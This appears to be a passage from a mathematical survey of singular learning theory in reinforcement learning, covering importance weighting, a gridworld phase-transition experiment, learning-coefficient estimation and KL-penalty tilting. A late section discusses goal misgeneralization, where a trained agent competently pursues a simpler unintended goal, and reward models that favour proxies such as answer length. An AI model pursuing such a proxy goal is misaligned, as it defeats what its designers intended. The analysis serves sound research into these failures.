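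The gridworld gives a plausible δλ. The mean estimated coefficient there is 28.4 on the first plateau of training and 126.2 on the second, a difference of about 98. If the regret gap is, say, 0.05, the right-hand side is 1,960 and n* is about 19,300 trajectories. (The equation has another solution just above n = 1, where the large-n formula doesn't apply.) The switch is abrupt. Near n*, each extra trajectory changes the free energy difference by about 0.045, so the odds go from 100 to 1 for the simple policy to 100 to 1 against it within roughly 200 trajectories.

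The switch is sharp, but its location is quite uncertain. The estimates on the second plateau have a standard deviation of 47, and changing the coefficient by that much in either direction puts n* between about 9,300 and 29,800. Multiplying the reward by ten lowers n* to about 1,400. Elliott and colleagues also point out that a different prior can delay or remove a transition. If the prior gives the complex region e^100 times less weight, the switch comes about 2,200 trajectories later. Under a Gaussian prior, a small shift in many parameters could have this effect.

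The timing of the switch also depends on chance, because the formula uses the estimated regret Gₙ rather than the true regret. The total n Gₙ(w₁) varies between data sets by about σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one trajectory's weighted cost. With σ = 0.5, this moves the switch by around 1,500 trajectories in either direction. Large importance weights make σ far larger, which makes the timing more uncertain.

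All of this concerns the posterior. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that singular learning theory in general is exact for Bayesian learning but applies to stochastic gradient descent only indirectly. Elliott and colleagues do link the two through the objective, by showing that the gradient of Gₙ is, apart from its sign and a baseline that averages out, a REINFORCE update reweighted for data from other policies. They leave open how the posterior's concentration relates to the policies that such updates produce.

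### Luck in the environment

The theorem's main assumption is that g(τ) ≥ 0 for every trajectory that any policy could produce, meaning that no episode's return exceeds the best expected return from its starting state. This holds in deterministic environments because the starting state and the actions determine the whole trajectory, so some policy produces it with certainty, and the best policy from that state does at least as well. The assumption implies that an optimal policy achieves the optimal return in every episode, not just on average, because regret that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero.

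The proof uses the assumption to control noise. Regret is the sum of q(τ; w) g(τ) over trajectories. If no term is negative and the sum is tiny, each term is tiny too, so every sampled cost shrinks as quickly as the regret when w approaches an optimum. Without the assumption, a tiny regret can be the sum of large gains and large losses that cancel on average but not quite in a finite sample.

Sampling noise can distort the posterior even when every policy is optimal. Suppose a lottery has two actions, where A always pays 0.5 and B pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Every policy is then optimal, so the regret landscape is flat, λ is 0, and the posterior ought to stay close to the prior. Now suppose a policy that picks A and B equally often has collected 10,000 trajectories. Among the roughly 5,000 plays of B, wins and losses typically differ by about 71. For a policy that picks B with probability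 p, the importance-weighted total n Gₙ is p × (losses − wins). If wins lead by 71, the posterior is proportional to e^(71p) times the prior, and almost all of it lies on policies that pick B nearly every time. The imbalance grows like √n, while log n is only 9.2 at this sample size. In the gridworld, many shortest routes also tie, but each has exactly zero regret, so the ties create no noise.

Some language-model training is deterministic in the required sense. When a model answers one prompt and a program marks the answer, appending a given token always has the same result, and the same answer always gets the same mark. The choice of prompt is random, but the prompt is part of the starting state, so V*(s₀) accounts for it. Agents that browse live websites, talk to simulated users or run tests that fail intermittently face random outcomes, and some of their episodes will beat the best expected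 return. Elliott and colleagues say that stochastic transitions will need new techniques, and suggest starting from work by Nagayasu and Watanabe on models where several different distributions are equally good. In those models, a larger term appears in the free energy.

Hidden information causes a related problem. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors and the agent cannot see which. Nothing is random once the episode has begun, and V*(s₀) is 1 from either starting state. But no policy can average more than 0.5, so the model does not contain the policy with zero average regret that the theorem requires.

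The theorem also does not strictly apply to ordinary neural networks, including the one in the paper. Networks usually compute action probabilities with a softmax, which gives every action a positive probability as long as the weights are finite. An optimal policy must give suboptimal trajectories zero probability, so a softmax network can approach one but never reach it. The appendix assumes a compact parameter space and allows optimal policies to lie on its boundary. The proof also needs the policy to be an analytic function of the parameters, and it is not obvious that a real network's parameters can be extended to include the infinite-weight limit while keeping the policy analytic. Even at finite weights, analyticity is a problem for the gridworld agent because it uses ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero. These gaps look more technical than the lottery, and a theorem for idealized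 networks may still describe real ones well.

### Policies that are not optimal

The stagewise argument compares a simple, worse policy with a complex, better one, so at least one of them is suboptimal. At a suboptimal policy the total cost is not close to zero, and the reasoning about small non-negative terms no longer helps. For such policies the revised theorem requires what Watanabe calls relatively finite variance. There must be a constant C such that, for all w near w₀ and data from any behavior parameters w′,

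average over τ from q(τ; w′) of [ (q(τ; w) − q(τ; w₀)) g(τ) / q(τ; w′) ]² ≤ C (G(w) − G(w₀)).

The left side is the mean squared change in one trajectory's weighted cost when the parameters move from w₀ to w, and the right side is proportional to the change in true regret. Elliott and colleagues prove that their sign assumption implies this condition at every optimum. They say one has to verify it at a degenerate local minimum that is not optimal.

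The condition is likely to fail at degenerate minima. Suppose the action probabilities change in proportion to a coordinate u. If regret rises like u², both sides of the inequality scale as u² and a suitable C exists. If regret rises only like u⁴, the left side still scales as u², so no C is large enough near u = 0. The noise in n Gₙ is then of order √n u. At the relevant distance, u ≈ n^(−1/4), the noise is of order n^(1/4), which exceeds any multiple of log n for large enough n. The condition is easiest to meet at regular minima, where λ depends only on the number of parameters and singular theory adds little.

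The two doors give an extreme case. Suppose a sign shows where the prize is, but the network ignores it and opens the left door with probability p. Suppose also that small steps toward reading the sign make the policy worse, so that ignoring it is a local minimum. Regret is then 0.5 for every p. Changing p changes the weighted cost of individual trajectories but not the regret, so the inequality would require a positive number to be at most zero. With 10,000 trajectories from a policy that opens both doors equally often, the estimated total costs of "always left" and "always right" typically differ by about 141 by chance.

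The gridworld's middle plateau seems to have the same defect. There the agent reaches the cheese when it lies up and to the left, and otherwise walks to the top-left corner and earns nothing. Every route to the corner earns the same in those failed episodes, so two networks that favor different routes have the same regret but assign different probabilities to the same failed trajectories. If the network can vary its route a little, the variance condition fails on this plateau, and the theorem does not cover one of the transitions it is meant to explain. The plateau may not even be a local minimum, since a run that later leaves it by small gradient steps could equally have been near a saddle point.

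A weaker result holds without the variance condition. Elliott and colleagues observe that the free energy formula holds at every local minimum if one replaces Gₙ with the true regret G. The distribution proportional to exp(−nG(w)) φ(w) is called the annealed posterior and contains no sampling noise. Their estimator of the learning coefficient targets this distribution. At each sampling step, the estimator draws fresh trajectories from the current parameters, which makes all importance weights equal to 1.

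The equation for n* carries over to this version, but n now only sets how heavily regret is weighted against volume, like an inverse temperature, and is no longer the number of training trajectories. One can still derive that probability moves from simple policies to complex ones as the weight on regret increases, but not that this happens after a specific number of episodes, such as 19,300. Kinzel's heavy-noise formula for the perceptron also replaces error on the sample with true error.

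### Data from the training run itself

The central limit theorem in the appendix assumes independent trajectories, but the trajectories sampled during training are not independent. The weighted cost of each freshly sampled trajectory still has the right mean given the past. A proof that used this weaker property instead of independence would be a martingale argument.

Such an argument would still have to show that the variance of the new term, given the past, settles down on average as the run goes on. If different runs end in different places, the variance settles at a different value in each, and the fluctuations follow a mixture of Gaussians instead of a single one. The free energy formula would probably still hold, since it only needs the noise to stay bounded. The argument would also have to show that no single trajectory dominates the sum, which requires a bound on moments slightly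 above the second that holds at all the parameters a run might visit.

Convergence must also be uniform in w, because the posterior integrates over all w. The appendix gets this uniformity by bounding high moments of the sum, adding one trajectory at a time. A cross term vanishes because the trajectories are independent and their centered costs have mean zero. It also vanishes for a martingale, so this step should carry over given the moment bounds.

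It is harder to correct for a trainer who chooses which trajectories to keep after seeing their rewards, because the costs of the remaining trajectories no longer have the right mean. The simplest case is keeping only successes. If every success earns the optimal return, all the retained costs are zero, so Gₙ(w) is zero for every policy.

The proof also requires the behavior parameters to converge to a point that is not optimal, whereas successful training drives them toward an optimum. Suppose the current policy makes a serious mistake in one of every thousand trajectories, and a candidate policy makes it in half of them. Each trajectory with the mistake then has a weight of 500, so its contribution to the average squared weight is 250. As the current policy's probability of making the mistake approaches zero, that contribution grows without limit. An agent that has stopped making mistakes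 collects almost no evidence about policies that make them, but computing the posterior requires comparing those policies too.

### How importance weights degrade

The weight of a trajectory is a product with one factor per action, so small differences between policies compound. Suppose the data come from a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the candidate would choose them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At each step the factor is 1.2 or 0.8. Its mean is 1 and its mean square is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. Over 64 steps, the length of an episode in the gridworld, the mean square of the weight is 1.04⁶⁴, or about 12. As a rule of thumb, 12 weighted trajectories then provide about as much information as one trajectory from the candidate. Over 1,000 steps the mean square is about 10¹⁷.

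None of this contradicts the theorem. For policies that give every trajectory in a finite set positive probability, the ratio between their probabilities is bounded, and Elliott and colleagues use a bound of this kind to prove the variance condition at optimal policies. In the example, that bound is about 117,000 for 64 steps and above 10⁷⁹ for 1,000. Any constant stops mattering as n → ∞, but no training run gets near the sample sizes needed for a constant like this. A language model's answer often has more than 1,000 tokens, although two versions of a model may agree almost completely on most of them, which keeps the factors closer to 1.

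The estimates are also usually too low. The mean weight is 1, but a typical weight in the 1,000-step example is about 10⁻⁹, and the mean depends on enormous weights that are too rare to appear in any realistic sample. Because costs are never negative, tiny weights produce an estimated regret near zero. A candidate can therefore look excellent only because it differs from the policies that collected the data.

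Suppose a model has answered 17 × 24 eight times, twice correctly, and a candidate policy always gives the same wrong number, which is not among the six wrong answers sampled. Every weight for this candidate is zero, so its estimated regret is 0, the same as for a policy that is always right, while its true regret is 1. Subtracting a baseline, as GRPO does with the group mean, would help by making the costs of correct answers negative, so that a policy that gives them scores better than one that avoids them. But the theorem requires g(τ) ≥ 0, which rules out negative costs. More data would eventually include the missing wrong answer, and a network cannot adjust each of its answers independently, but for long answers there are far more possible mistakes than samples.

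Statisticians encountered a milder form of the problem much earlier. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) covers covariate shift, Shimodaira's term from 2000 for data whose inputs have different distributions in training and in use, while the rule that links inputs to outputs stays the same. The weight of an example is then the probability of its input in use divided by its probability in training. This ratio does not depend on the candidate model, so the reweighted sample is the same for every candidate. In reinforcement learning, the candidate's own probabilities form the numerator, so a candidate can reduce the weight of a bad example by making it improbable.

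In this easier setting, *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference* (2021) extends WAIC, Watanabe's estimate of a Bayesian model's error on new data, to weighted problems that include covariate shift and causal inference. The new criterion needs only one run of posterior sampling, and for large samples it is unbiased even when the model is singular. So singular models can be analyzed under reweighting in at least some problems. But the criterion estimates prediction error, not the free energy of a region, so it doesn't give a critical sample size.

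A common way to stabilize the weights, also due to Shimodaira, is to raise them to a power between 0 and 1. With the power ½, the mean square of the weights in the two-action example is exactly 1 at any length. But the average weight falls to 0.72 over 64 steps and to 0.006 over 1,000, so the estimate is biased. It no longer averages to G(w), and the posterior weighs parameters by a different function, which depends on the policies that collected the data. GRPO avoids the long product by using a separate ratio for each token, but its estimate of the candidate's return is also biased. Practical algorithms can tolerate this because they only need a useful direction for the next small update, after which they collect new data. A posterior, however, compares policies that are far apart, where the choice of weights matters most.

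## Gradient training compared with the posterior

Practical training never computes this posterior, but Elliott and colleagues use it to predict how ordinary policy gradient training will behave. They predict that regret will fall in sudden drops between plateaus and that the LLC will rise at each drop. They tested both predictions in the mouse-and-cheese environment.

### The gridworld experiment

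The grid has 13 × 13 squares, and the outer ring is wall. The network receives the positions of the walls, the mouse and the cheese and outputs one of four directions. A move into a wall leaves the mouse where it was. Two settings, α and γ, vary between runs. The cheese is placed on a random square with probability α and in the top-left corner otherwise. The discount factor γ reduces the reward with each step, so ten extra steps lower it by 26 percent at γ = 0.97 and by 10 percent at γ = 0.99.

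Elliott and colleagues train a convolutional network with plain REINFORCE and no baseline. They credit each action with the reward that follows it, discounted from that action onward. This common form of the update omits the factor γᵗ and need not be the gradient of any function, so even in this small experiment, training does not exactly descend the theory's regret.

The experiments included 14 or 15 training runs at each of twelve settings, with α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99. After a brief random start, most runs passed through three phases. The LLC measurements used 25 runs at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98.

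| Phase | Behaviour | Regret | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, whatever it sees | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner without wasted moves, through the cheese if it lies on the way | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The regrets here follow from the rules of the grid for ideal versions of the three policies, while the LLC figures are averages from the experiment. Phase 2 is "2b" in the paper's notation, where "2a" is the policy of heading for the corner and ignoring the cheese. A program assigned a checkpoint to a phase when the distance between the network's action probabilities and those of the phase's ideal policy was within 15 percent of the maximum possible distance, measured from zero. Any threshold between 8 and 16 percent gave roughly the same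 transition times.

Both predictions held. The LLC estimate rose steeply at each drop in regret, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call opposing staircases. In the second half of phase 3, the estimate drifted down while the policy barely changed. This also fits the theory, since among policies with equal regret the posterior favours those with lower λ. The LLC estimate is not simply tracking the overall size of the weights, which grew steadily with no steps or late decline.

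In this experiment, regret could have fallen smoothly instead of in stages, or the LLC could have stayed level or dropped as the policy improved. A drop in both regret and the LLC would have been the most damaging result, because the posterior puts more weight on a better and simpler policy at every sample size and so never switches to it. The prediction that regret would fall in stages was the safer one, since other researchers had already seen deep reinforcement learning proceed that way. Elliott and colleagues also chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 because these values gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. The new evidence is therefore mainly the rise in the LLC, and its strength depends on how accurate the LLC estimator is.

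### Estimating the LLC of a policy

Elliott and colleagues use Lau and colleagues' estimator with regret in place of loss. The sampling starts at a checkpoint w\*, and each step combines a move down the regret gradient, the spring's pull back toward w\*, and a random kick to every weight. If the steps are small enough, the visited parameters approximately follow the distribution

exp(−κ G(w) − (s/2) |w − w\*|²),

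where G is the regret, κ = 1,000 plays the part of the sample size and s = 200 is the stiffness of the spring. The estimate is

κ × (average regret along the chain − regret at w\*).

If regret rises as ½cu² along a direction u, that direction adds ½ × κc/(κc + s) to the estimate. With curvature c = 2 this is 0.45, close to the theoretical ½, but with c = 0.02 it is only 0.045. The estimate therefore mostly ignores directions in which regret rises slowly, and the spring's stiffness, s, determines how steep the rise must be for a direction to count.

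The sampler's settings need careful tuning even in supervised learning. If the spring is weak and the noise small, the chain may find a better policy than w\*, in which case the sampler is training the network. If the spring is too stiff, the chain stays so close to w\* that noise obscures the differences in regret. Sampling with a constant step size also adds a bias that nobody has quantified for networks like these. Regret varies more between chains than supervised loss does, so Elliott and colleagues use five chains instead of the usual four. Each chain runs for 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, so one estimate takes 144 million episodes.

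A problem more specific to reinforcement learning is that regret has a maximum. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so even a badly damaged classifier has a loss that can guide the sampler back. At these settings, a mouse that never reaches the cheese has a regret of 0.86, and so does any equally useless policy nearby. Once the chain enters that region, little besides the spring term, which pulls it toward its starting point, brings it back.

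The maximum regret also limits the LLC estimate, which cannot exceed κ × (0.86 − regret at w\*). This limit is about 350 in phase 1, 490 in phase 2 and 860 in phase 3. It rises as regret falls because a better policy's regret can increase more. If the noise raised every policy's regret to the maximum, opposing staircases would appear even if the theory were false. The estimates are well below the limits, at 8, 26 and 38 percent of them. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC estimate was a linear function of regret and rejected that hypothesis across the 25 runs (p = 0.00014). However, part of the rise in the estimates could still come from the rising limit.

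Dividing the phase 3 estimate by κ shows that the sampled neighbours of an optimal network had an average regret of 0.33, almost as high as the phase 2 policy's. The LLC is defined by vanishingly small increases in regret, so the estimate describes a much wider neighbourhood than the theorem's. The estimate may still rank policies correctly by how easily noise damages them.

### Timing and skipped phases

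All runs entered phase 1 early, but the time at which they moved on to phase 2 varied a lot. Elliott and colleagues fitted it with

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent's reward counts. The fit is excellent, with R² = 0.993 and a worst relative error of 9.1 percent. However, it is an ordinary regression on two training settings. No LLC enters it, so its accuracy does not support the free energy formula.

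The free energy formula also predicts when the transition happens, because the critical sample size depends on δλ/δG. Elliott and colleagues argue that the sets of policies making up the phases do not depend on α or γ when both are strictly between 0 and 1. If δλ is therefore constant, changing α or γ changes only the regret gap, δG. For ideal policies at γ = 0.98, the gap between phases 1 and 2 is about 0.07 when the cheese is in the corner, where the phase 1 mouse wastes an average of 4.4 moves bumping into walls. The gap is about 0.19 when the cheese is on a random square, because the phase 1 mouse reaches it in 8 percent of episodes and the phase 2 mouse in 29 percent. Raising α puts the cheese on a random square more often, so the gap widens and the transition should come sooner.

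Going from α = 0.4 to 0.6 at γ = 0.98 should cut the critical sample size by about a fifth, but in the experiment the fitted time rises by 16 percent. Going from γ = 0.97 to 0.99 at α = 0.4 should raise the critical size by about a quarter, but the fitted time rises by a factor of 2.7. The comparison is rough, since it assumes ideal policies and ignores the prior, but in the first case the predicted and fitted changes go in opposite directions.

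One possible explanation is that gradient training depends on the slope at the network's current parameters, whereas the posterior depends on how the policies at either end of the transition compare. Suppose the network leaves phase 1 by first learning not to bump into walls. The benefit of learning this comes mostly from corner episodes, which become rarer as α rises. Each move saved is worth about 1 − γ, which shrinks as γ approaches 1. Both effects would lengthen the plateau.

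The theory is better at predicting which phases occur. At γ = 0.99 with α = 0.6 or 0.7, every run went directly from phase 1 to phase 3, as did some runs at γ = 0.98 with α = 0.7. The posterior skips a phase whose free energy is never the lowest. Dividing the free energy by log n gives (n / log n) G + λ, so phase 2 can have the lowest free energy at some n only if its λ lies below the line joining phases 1 and 3 on a plot of λ against regret G. Raising α or γ brings the regret of phase 2 relatively closer to that of phase 1, which makes skipping more likely, as observed.

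But at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, where the networks spent a long time in phase 2, the line passes through about 110 and the mean estimate for phase 2 is 126. On these figures, the posterior would skip phase 2. The difference is less than two standard errors, so better estimates could still agree with the theory.

### Saddle points as a rival explanation

Opposing staircases also appear in a theory that doesn't use a posterior. Chen and colleagues review work on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between their weight matrices. Gradient descent in these networks can pass close to a series of saddle points, each with lower loss than the last. A saddle point has zero gradient but is not a minimum, so training slows down near it and then escapes along a downhill direction.

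The smallest example has two weights in a row whose product s should equal a target σ. If the weights start out equal and the loss is ½(σ − s)², then s changes at the rate 2s(σ − s). It grows slowly near zero, then quickly, then slowly again near the target. Starting from s = 0.001, a feature with σ = 1 is half learned at time 3.5, and a feature with σ = 0.25 at time 11. When a network has to learn both, its loss drops, plateaus and drops again. The rank of the weight matrix increases by one with each feature, so complexity measured by rank rises as the loss falls.

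This happens with exact gradients on a fixed objective, regardless of the amount of data, so the staircases alone cannot show that a posterior governs training. Varying the batch size could help tell the two explanations apart. In the gridworld, every step uses fresh episodes, so the number of steps and the amount of data grow together. If the amount of data determines when the transition happens, doubling the batch size should halve the number of steps needed to reach it. If the run is escaping from a saddle, the number of steps should stay about the same, unless sampling noise starts the escape.

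### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The two accounts may be compatible. Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that each dynamical transition between two plateaus has a corresponding Bayesian phase transition between the same two regions. The hypothesis does not specify the step at which the dynamical transition happens, and it allows for Bayesian transitions that no training run follows.

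The first supervised evidence comes from the network with six features and two hidden dimensions. Ordinary SGD on this network produces opposing staircases, in which the loss falls in steps while λ rises in steps. The value of λ can be calculated exactly for several of the critical points. It is 1.5 higher for the hexagon than for the pentagon because the hexagon's sixth weight vector fixes two coordinates and a bias that were free in the pentagon, and each fixed parameter adds ½.

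A variant of the pentagon with a slightly positive sixth bias has the same λ as the hexagon but a higher loss (0.0618 against 0.0482). According to the two leading terms of the free energy formula, the hexagon therefore has lower free energy than the variant at every sample size. A run that settled at the variant and then moved to the hexagon would contradict the hypothesis, because it would make a dynamical transition with no underlying Bayesian transition.

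Elliott and colleagues also cite experiments on transformers, including those of Hoogland and colleagues, but these also show only that the loss and the LLC estimate change together. An explanation would need a reason why gradient training should sample from anything like the posterior.

The usual reason is noise. Near a minimum where the loss is ½cw², take gradient steps with learning rate η and gradient noise of variance C. Each step multiplies the variance of w by (1 − ηc)² and adds η²C. The two effects balance when the variance is about ηC/(2c), which is the variance of the Gibbs distribution exp(−½cw²/T) at temperature

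T = ηC/2.

The posterior exp(−nL) has temperature 1/n, so near this minimum constant-rate SGD behaves like a posterior with n = 2/(ηC). With η = 0.01 and C = 1, n is 200 whether SGD has run for a thousand steps or a million.

Even where a Gibbs distribution accurately describes the steady state of training, training for longer does not have the same effect as adding data. The posterior would move to a more complex solution as data accumulate, but the steady state would do so only if the learning rate or the noise fell. In large networks, uneven noise also makes the steady state deviate from the Gibbs form.

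### Noise that depends on the policy

In reinforcement learning the noise comes partly from the policy's own choices, so its strength changes as the policy learns. Suppose there are two actions, with reward 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. The policy picks the right action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only parameter. With one sample and no baseline, the REINFORCE gradient is 1 − p after a success and 0 after a failure. Its average is p(1 − p), and its variance is

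p(1 − p)² − p²(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)³.

The variance is largest at p = 0.25, where it is about 0.105. It falls to 0.0009 at p = 0.9 and to about one millionth at p = 0.99. If temperature is proportional to the variance, it falls by a factor of about 100,000 as learning raises p from 0.25 to 0.99, with no change in the learning rate.

There is no steady state either. The average gradient is positive at every finite θ, so θ keeps growing, roughly as log(ηt) after t steps, and regret shrinks as 1/(ηt). Gradient noise also vanishes at a perfect solution in supervised learning, where a classifier fits every example with certainty. Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning when p, the probability of the right answer, is small. At p = 0.001, the average gradient and its variance are both about 0.001, so the policy hardly moves although its regret is near the maximum. Supervised training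 on the right answer would have a gradient of 0.999 there. A Gibbs distribution gives such a policy little weight, but a training run that starts there can stay for a very long time.

Changing the baseline changes the gradient noise but not the objective. Subtracting the current success rate p from each reward leaves the average gradient at p(1 − p), but the variance becomes p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)². The variance is zero at p = 0.5, where successes and failures push θ up by the same amount. At p = 0.9 it is 0.058, which is 64 times the value without a baseline. Averaging over a larger group of samples lowers the variance. The posterior doesn't depend on the baseline or the group size, so a run's temperature can't be inferred from its objective.

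*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) derives such dynamics for a two-armed slot machine. It uses natural policy gradient, which rescales each update so that it does not depend on how the policy is parametrized. For small learning rates η, the probability x of choosing the first arm drifts toward favoring the better arm at a rate proportional to ηx(1 − x), and it also diffuses. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the diffusion coefficient is ½η²x(1 − x)³ to leading order. This has the same form as the variance above, but it describes x rather than θ.

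Noisy rewards or a baseline add a weaker drift, of order η², that pushes the policy away from certainty. Fabbricatore and Palyulin compare these terms to selection, mutation and genetic drift in population genetics. One could check the resulting equation against the average path of 100 simulated runs.

To build an equilibrium theory, they then treat an agent with many simultaneous choices and random average rewards as a disordered magnet and apply the replica method. Near policies that are almost certain of one action, the square root of the learning rate η acts like a temperature, so lowering the rate during training amounts to slow cooling. The calculation gives the whole landscape a single temperature, but in their own two-armed equation the diffusion depends on the policy. The scaling also differs, since the ratio of diffusion to drift in that equation is proportional to η, not to its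 square root. The qualitative advice to start with a high learning rate and reduce it still holds, but the equilibrium description behind it is less secure.

### When a simpler policy wins

Elliott and colleagues nonetheless use the posterior to reason about what training may leave behind. Rearranged, the equation for the critical sample size shows when the posterior prefers a simpler policy with higher regret:

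δλ > (n / log n) δG.

They apply this to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. In their example run, stopping training at step 2,000 would have left a mouse that heads for the corner, although the designer may have wanted it to look for cheese. They cite Langosco and colleagues, who had already suggested a bias toward simplicity as the main cause of goal misgeneralization.

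If the cheese is always in the corner during training, both goals give zero regret, so δG = 0 and the posterior favors the simpler policy however large n becomes. If the cheese appears on a random square in one episode in a thousand, the regret gap between phases 2 and 3 is about 0.0006. With the measured δλ of about 200, the posterior then switches to the cheese-seeking policy after roughly 5 million episodes, compared with about 4,600 at α = 0.6. This suggests that rare exceptions do correct the goal, but only after far more training.

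The wider argument is about safety guarantees that assume training gets close to an optimal, safe policy. Elliott and colleagues call a policy misaligned if its regret exceeds the optimum by more than an allowed gap, and conclude that such a policy may still have a higher posterior probability than the optimal one if it is simple enough. They apply the same reasoning to reward models, where a rule such as "longer answers are better" may be simpler to represent than real quality and fit the preference data nearly as well.

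Applying the conclusion to a trained network requires treating n as the number of training episodes. Elliott and colleagues offer this as an analogy, and it gave the wrong direction for the effect of α on the first gridworld transition. Applying the conclusion also requires evidence that the unwanted policy has the lower λ. λ depends on volumes in parameter space, so a goal that is simple to describe in words need not have a low λ. The answer also depends on the scale of the reward, which is arbitrary. Finally, regret is a poor measure of misalignment when training never distinguishes the unwanted policy from the wanted one. If the cheese is always in the corner, for example, the unwanted policy has no regret.

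That last case is also where the LLC might be most useful in practice. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated the LLCs of networks trained on mixed episodes, using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. Phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret on these episodes, yet the transition between them often appeared as a spike or a change of slope in the estimate. A change of goal might therefore be detectable without testing the agent where the two goals conflict. The signal is unreliable so far, because these estimates varied much more within and between runs than those made on the training distribution.

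## The equilibrium set by a KL penalty

The posterior over parameters describes gradient training only by analogy. A KL penalty gives reinforcement learning a second equilibrium, and this one follows directly from the training objective. It is a distribution over answers, in which the reference model replaces the prior and the reward replaces fit. It doesn't depend on parameter volumes or learning coefficients.

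### The tilted policy

With a KL penalty of strength β, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

If π can be any distribution over answers, the best choice is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes, is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log [π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective gives

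J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*),

where KL(π, π\*) is the average over π of log [π(y) / π\*(y)]. This divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum.

In physics terms, an answer y has energy −r(y), β is the temperature, Z is the partition function, and −β log Z is the free energy. Earlier sections leave the factor of temperature out of the free energy. A high temperature keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a low one concentrates it on the highest-reward answers. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies the same correspondence to trajectories, where the derivative of log Z with respect to inverse temperature is the expected return.

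In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes's rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence and π\* is the posterior. Maximizing J is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by the closest member of a chosen family of distributions. On this reading, the penalty both guards against bad rewards and preserves the variety of the original model. Without it, maximizing even a perfect reward would put all the policy's probability on the top-scoring answers. Doubling every reward has the same effect on π\* as halving β, so the arbitrary scale of rewards matters here too.

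The developer normally fixes the reference model, the reward and β before training, and these determine π\*. The target therefore stays fixed while the sampled answers change, so training maximizes a single function, unlike repeated retraining on performative data. J is also concave in π, so it has no suboptimal local maxima in the space of distributions, whereas a student perceptron can get stuck at a mediocre solution.

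The target does move if the developer updates the reward model during the run or replaces the reference model. Replacing the reference model has a predictable effect. If each round reaches its optimum and the resulting policy becomes the next reference, each round multiplies the probability of y by exp(r(y)/β), up to normalization. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that after k rounds, the policy is the optimum for the original reference with a KL coefficient of β/k.

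For agents in random environments, tilting whole episodes gives the wrong target, because an episode's probability depends partly on chance outcomes that the policy doesn't control. In the earlier lottery, A always gives 0.5 and B gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. Tilting at β = 0.1 would mostly produce episodes in which B gives 1, but no policy can make B give 1 more than half the time. Tilting in effect values B at β log(average of exp(r/β)), or about 0.93. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives this optimistic value for uncertain rewards. The objective J uses the average reward, which is 0.5 for both options, so its optimum leaves the reference probabilities of A and B unchanged.

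### A steep curve and a true transition

Suppose the reference model gives answers with reward 1 a total probability of 10⁻⁶, and all other answers earn 0. Tilting multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by exp(1/β), so

log-odds of a rewarded answer ≈ −13.8 + 1/β.

At β = 0.1, about 2 percent of answers are rewarded ones. Their share reaches half at β ≈ 0.072 and 99.8 percent at β = 0.05. It rises from 10 to 90 percent as β falls from 0.086 to 0.062.

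*SAGE* (2026) proves a general bound for the flat part of this curve. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and the reference model earns a positive reward with probability p, then the probability of any set of answers differs between π\* and π_ref by at most (exp(r_max/β) − 1)p. At β = 0.1 the bound is 0.022, nearly the exact difference. Below β ≈ 0.072 the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

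The curve is steep but has no kink, because Z is a finite sum when answers have limited length. A true transition requires a limit in which good answers become rarer while their reward grows.

Take an answer of m tokens, each of which the reference model gets right with probability ½, and let only a completely correct answer earn a reward. For m = 20 its reference probability is about 10⁻⁶. If the reward is 0.05m, which is 1 for 20 tokens, then

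log-odds ≈ m (0.05/β − log 2).

The halfway point is β ≈ 0.072 at every length, but the curve around it gets steeper as length increases. At 200 tokens, the share rises from 10 to 90 percent as β falls from 0.073 to 0.071. In the limit as m goes to infinity, there is a phase transition in the physicists' sense. The share jumps from 0 to 1 at the halfway point, and log Z per token tends to the larger of 0 and 0.05/β − log 2, which has a kink at that same β.

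With verifiable rewards, however, a correct answer usually earns 1 regardless of its length. The halfway point is then β = 1/(m log 2), which falls toward zero as answers get longer. At any fixed β, a long enough correct answer stays about as rare as it was under the reference model. To still see the transition as m grows, one would have to lower β in proportion to 1/m.

The transition also depends on the reward being all-or-nothing. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) analyzes a model whose next token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text and whose reward is a sum of local rewards along the answer. Z can then be computed from the mth power of a matrix whose entries are reference probabilities times exp(local reward/β). For long answers, log Z per token approaches the logarithm of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Under the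 paper's assumptions, this eigenvalue stays distinct from the others, so it is smooth in β and there is no transition. Physicists use the same argument for one-dimensional magnets with short-range forces.

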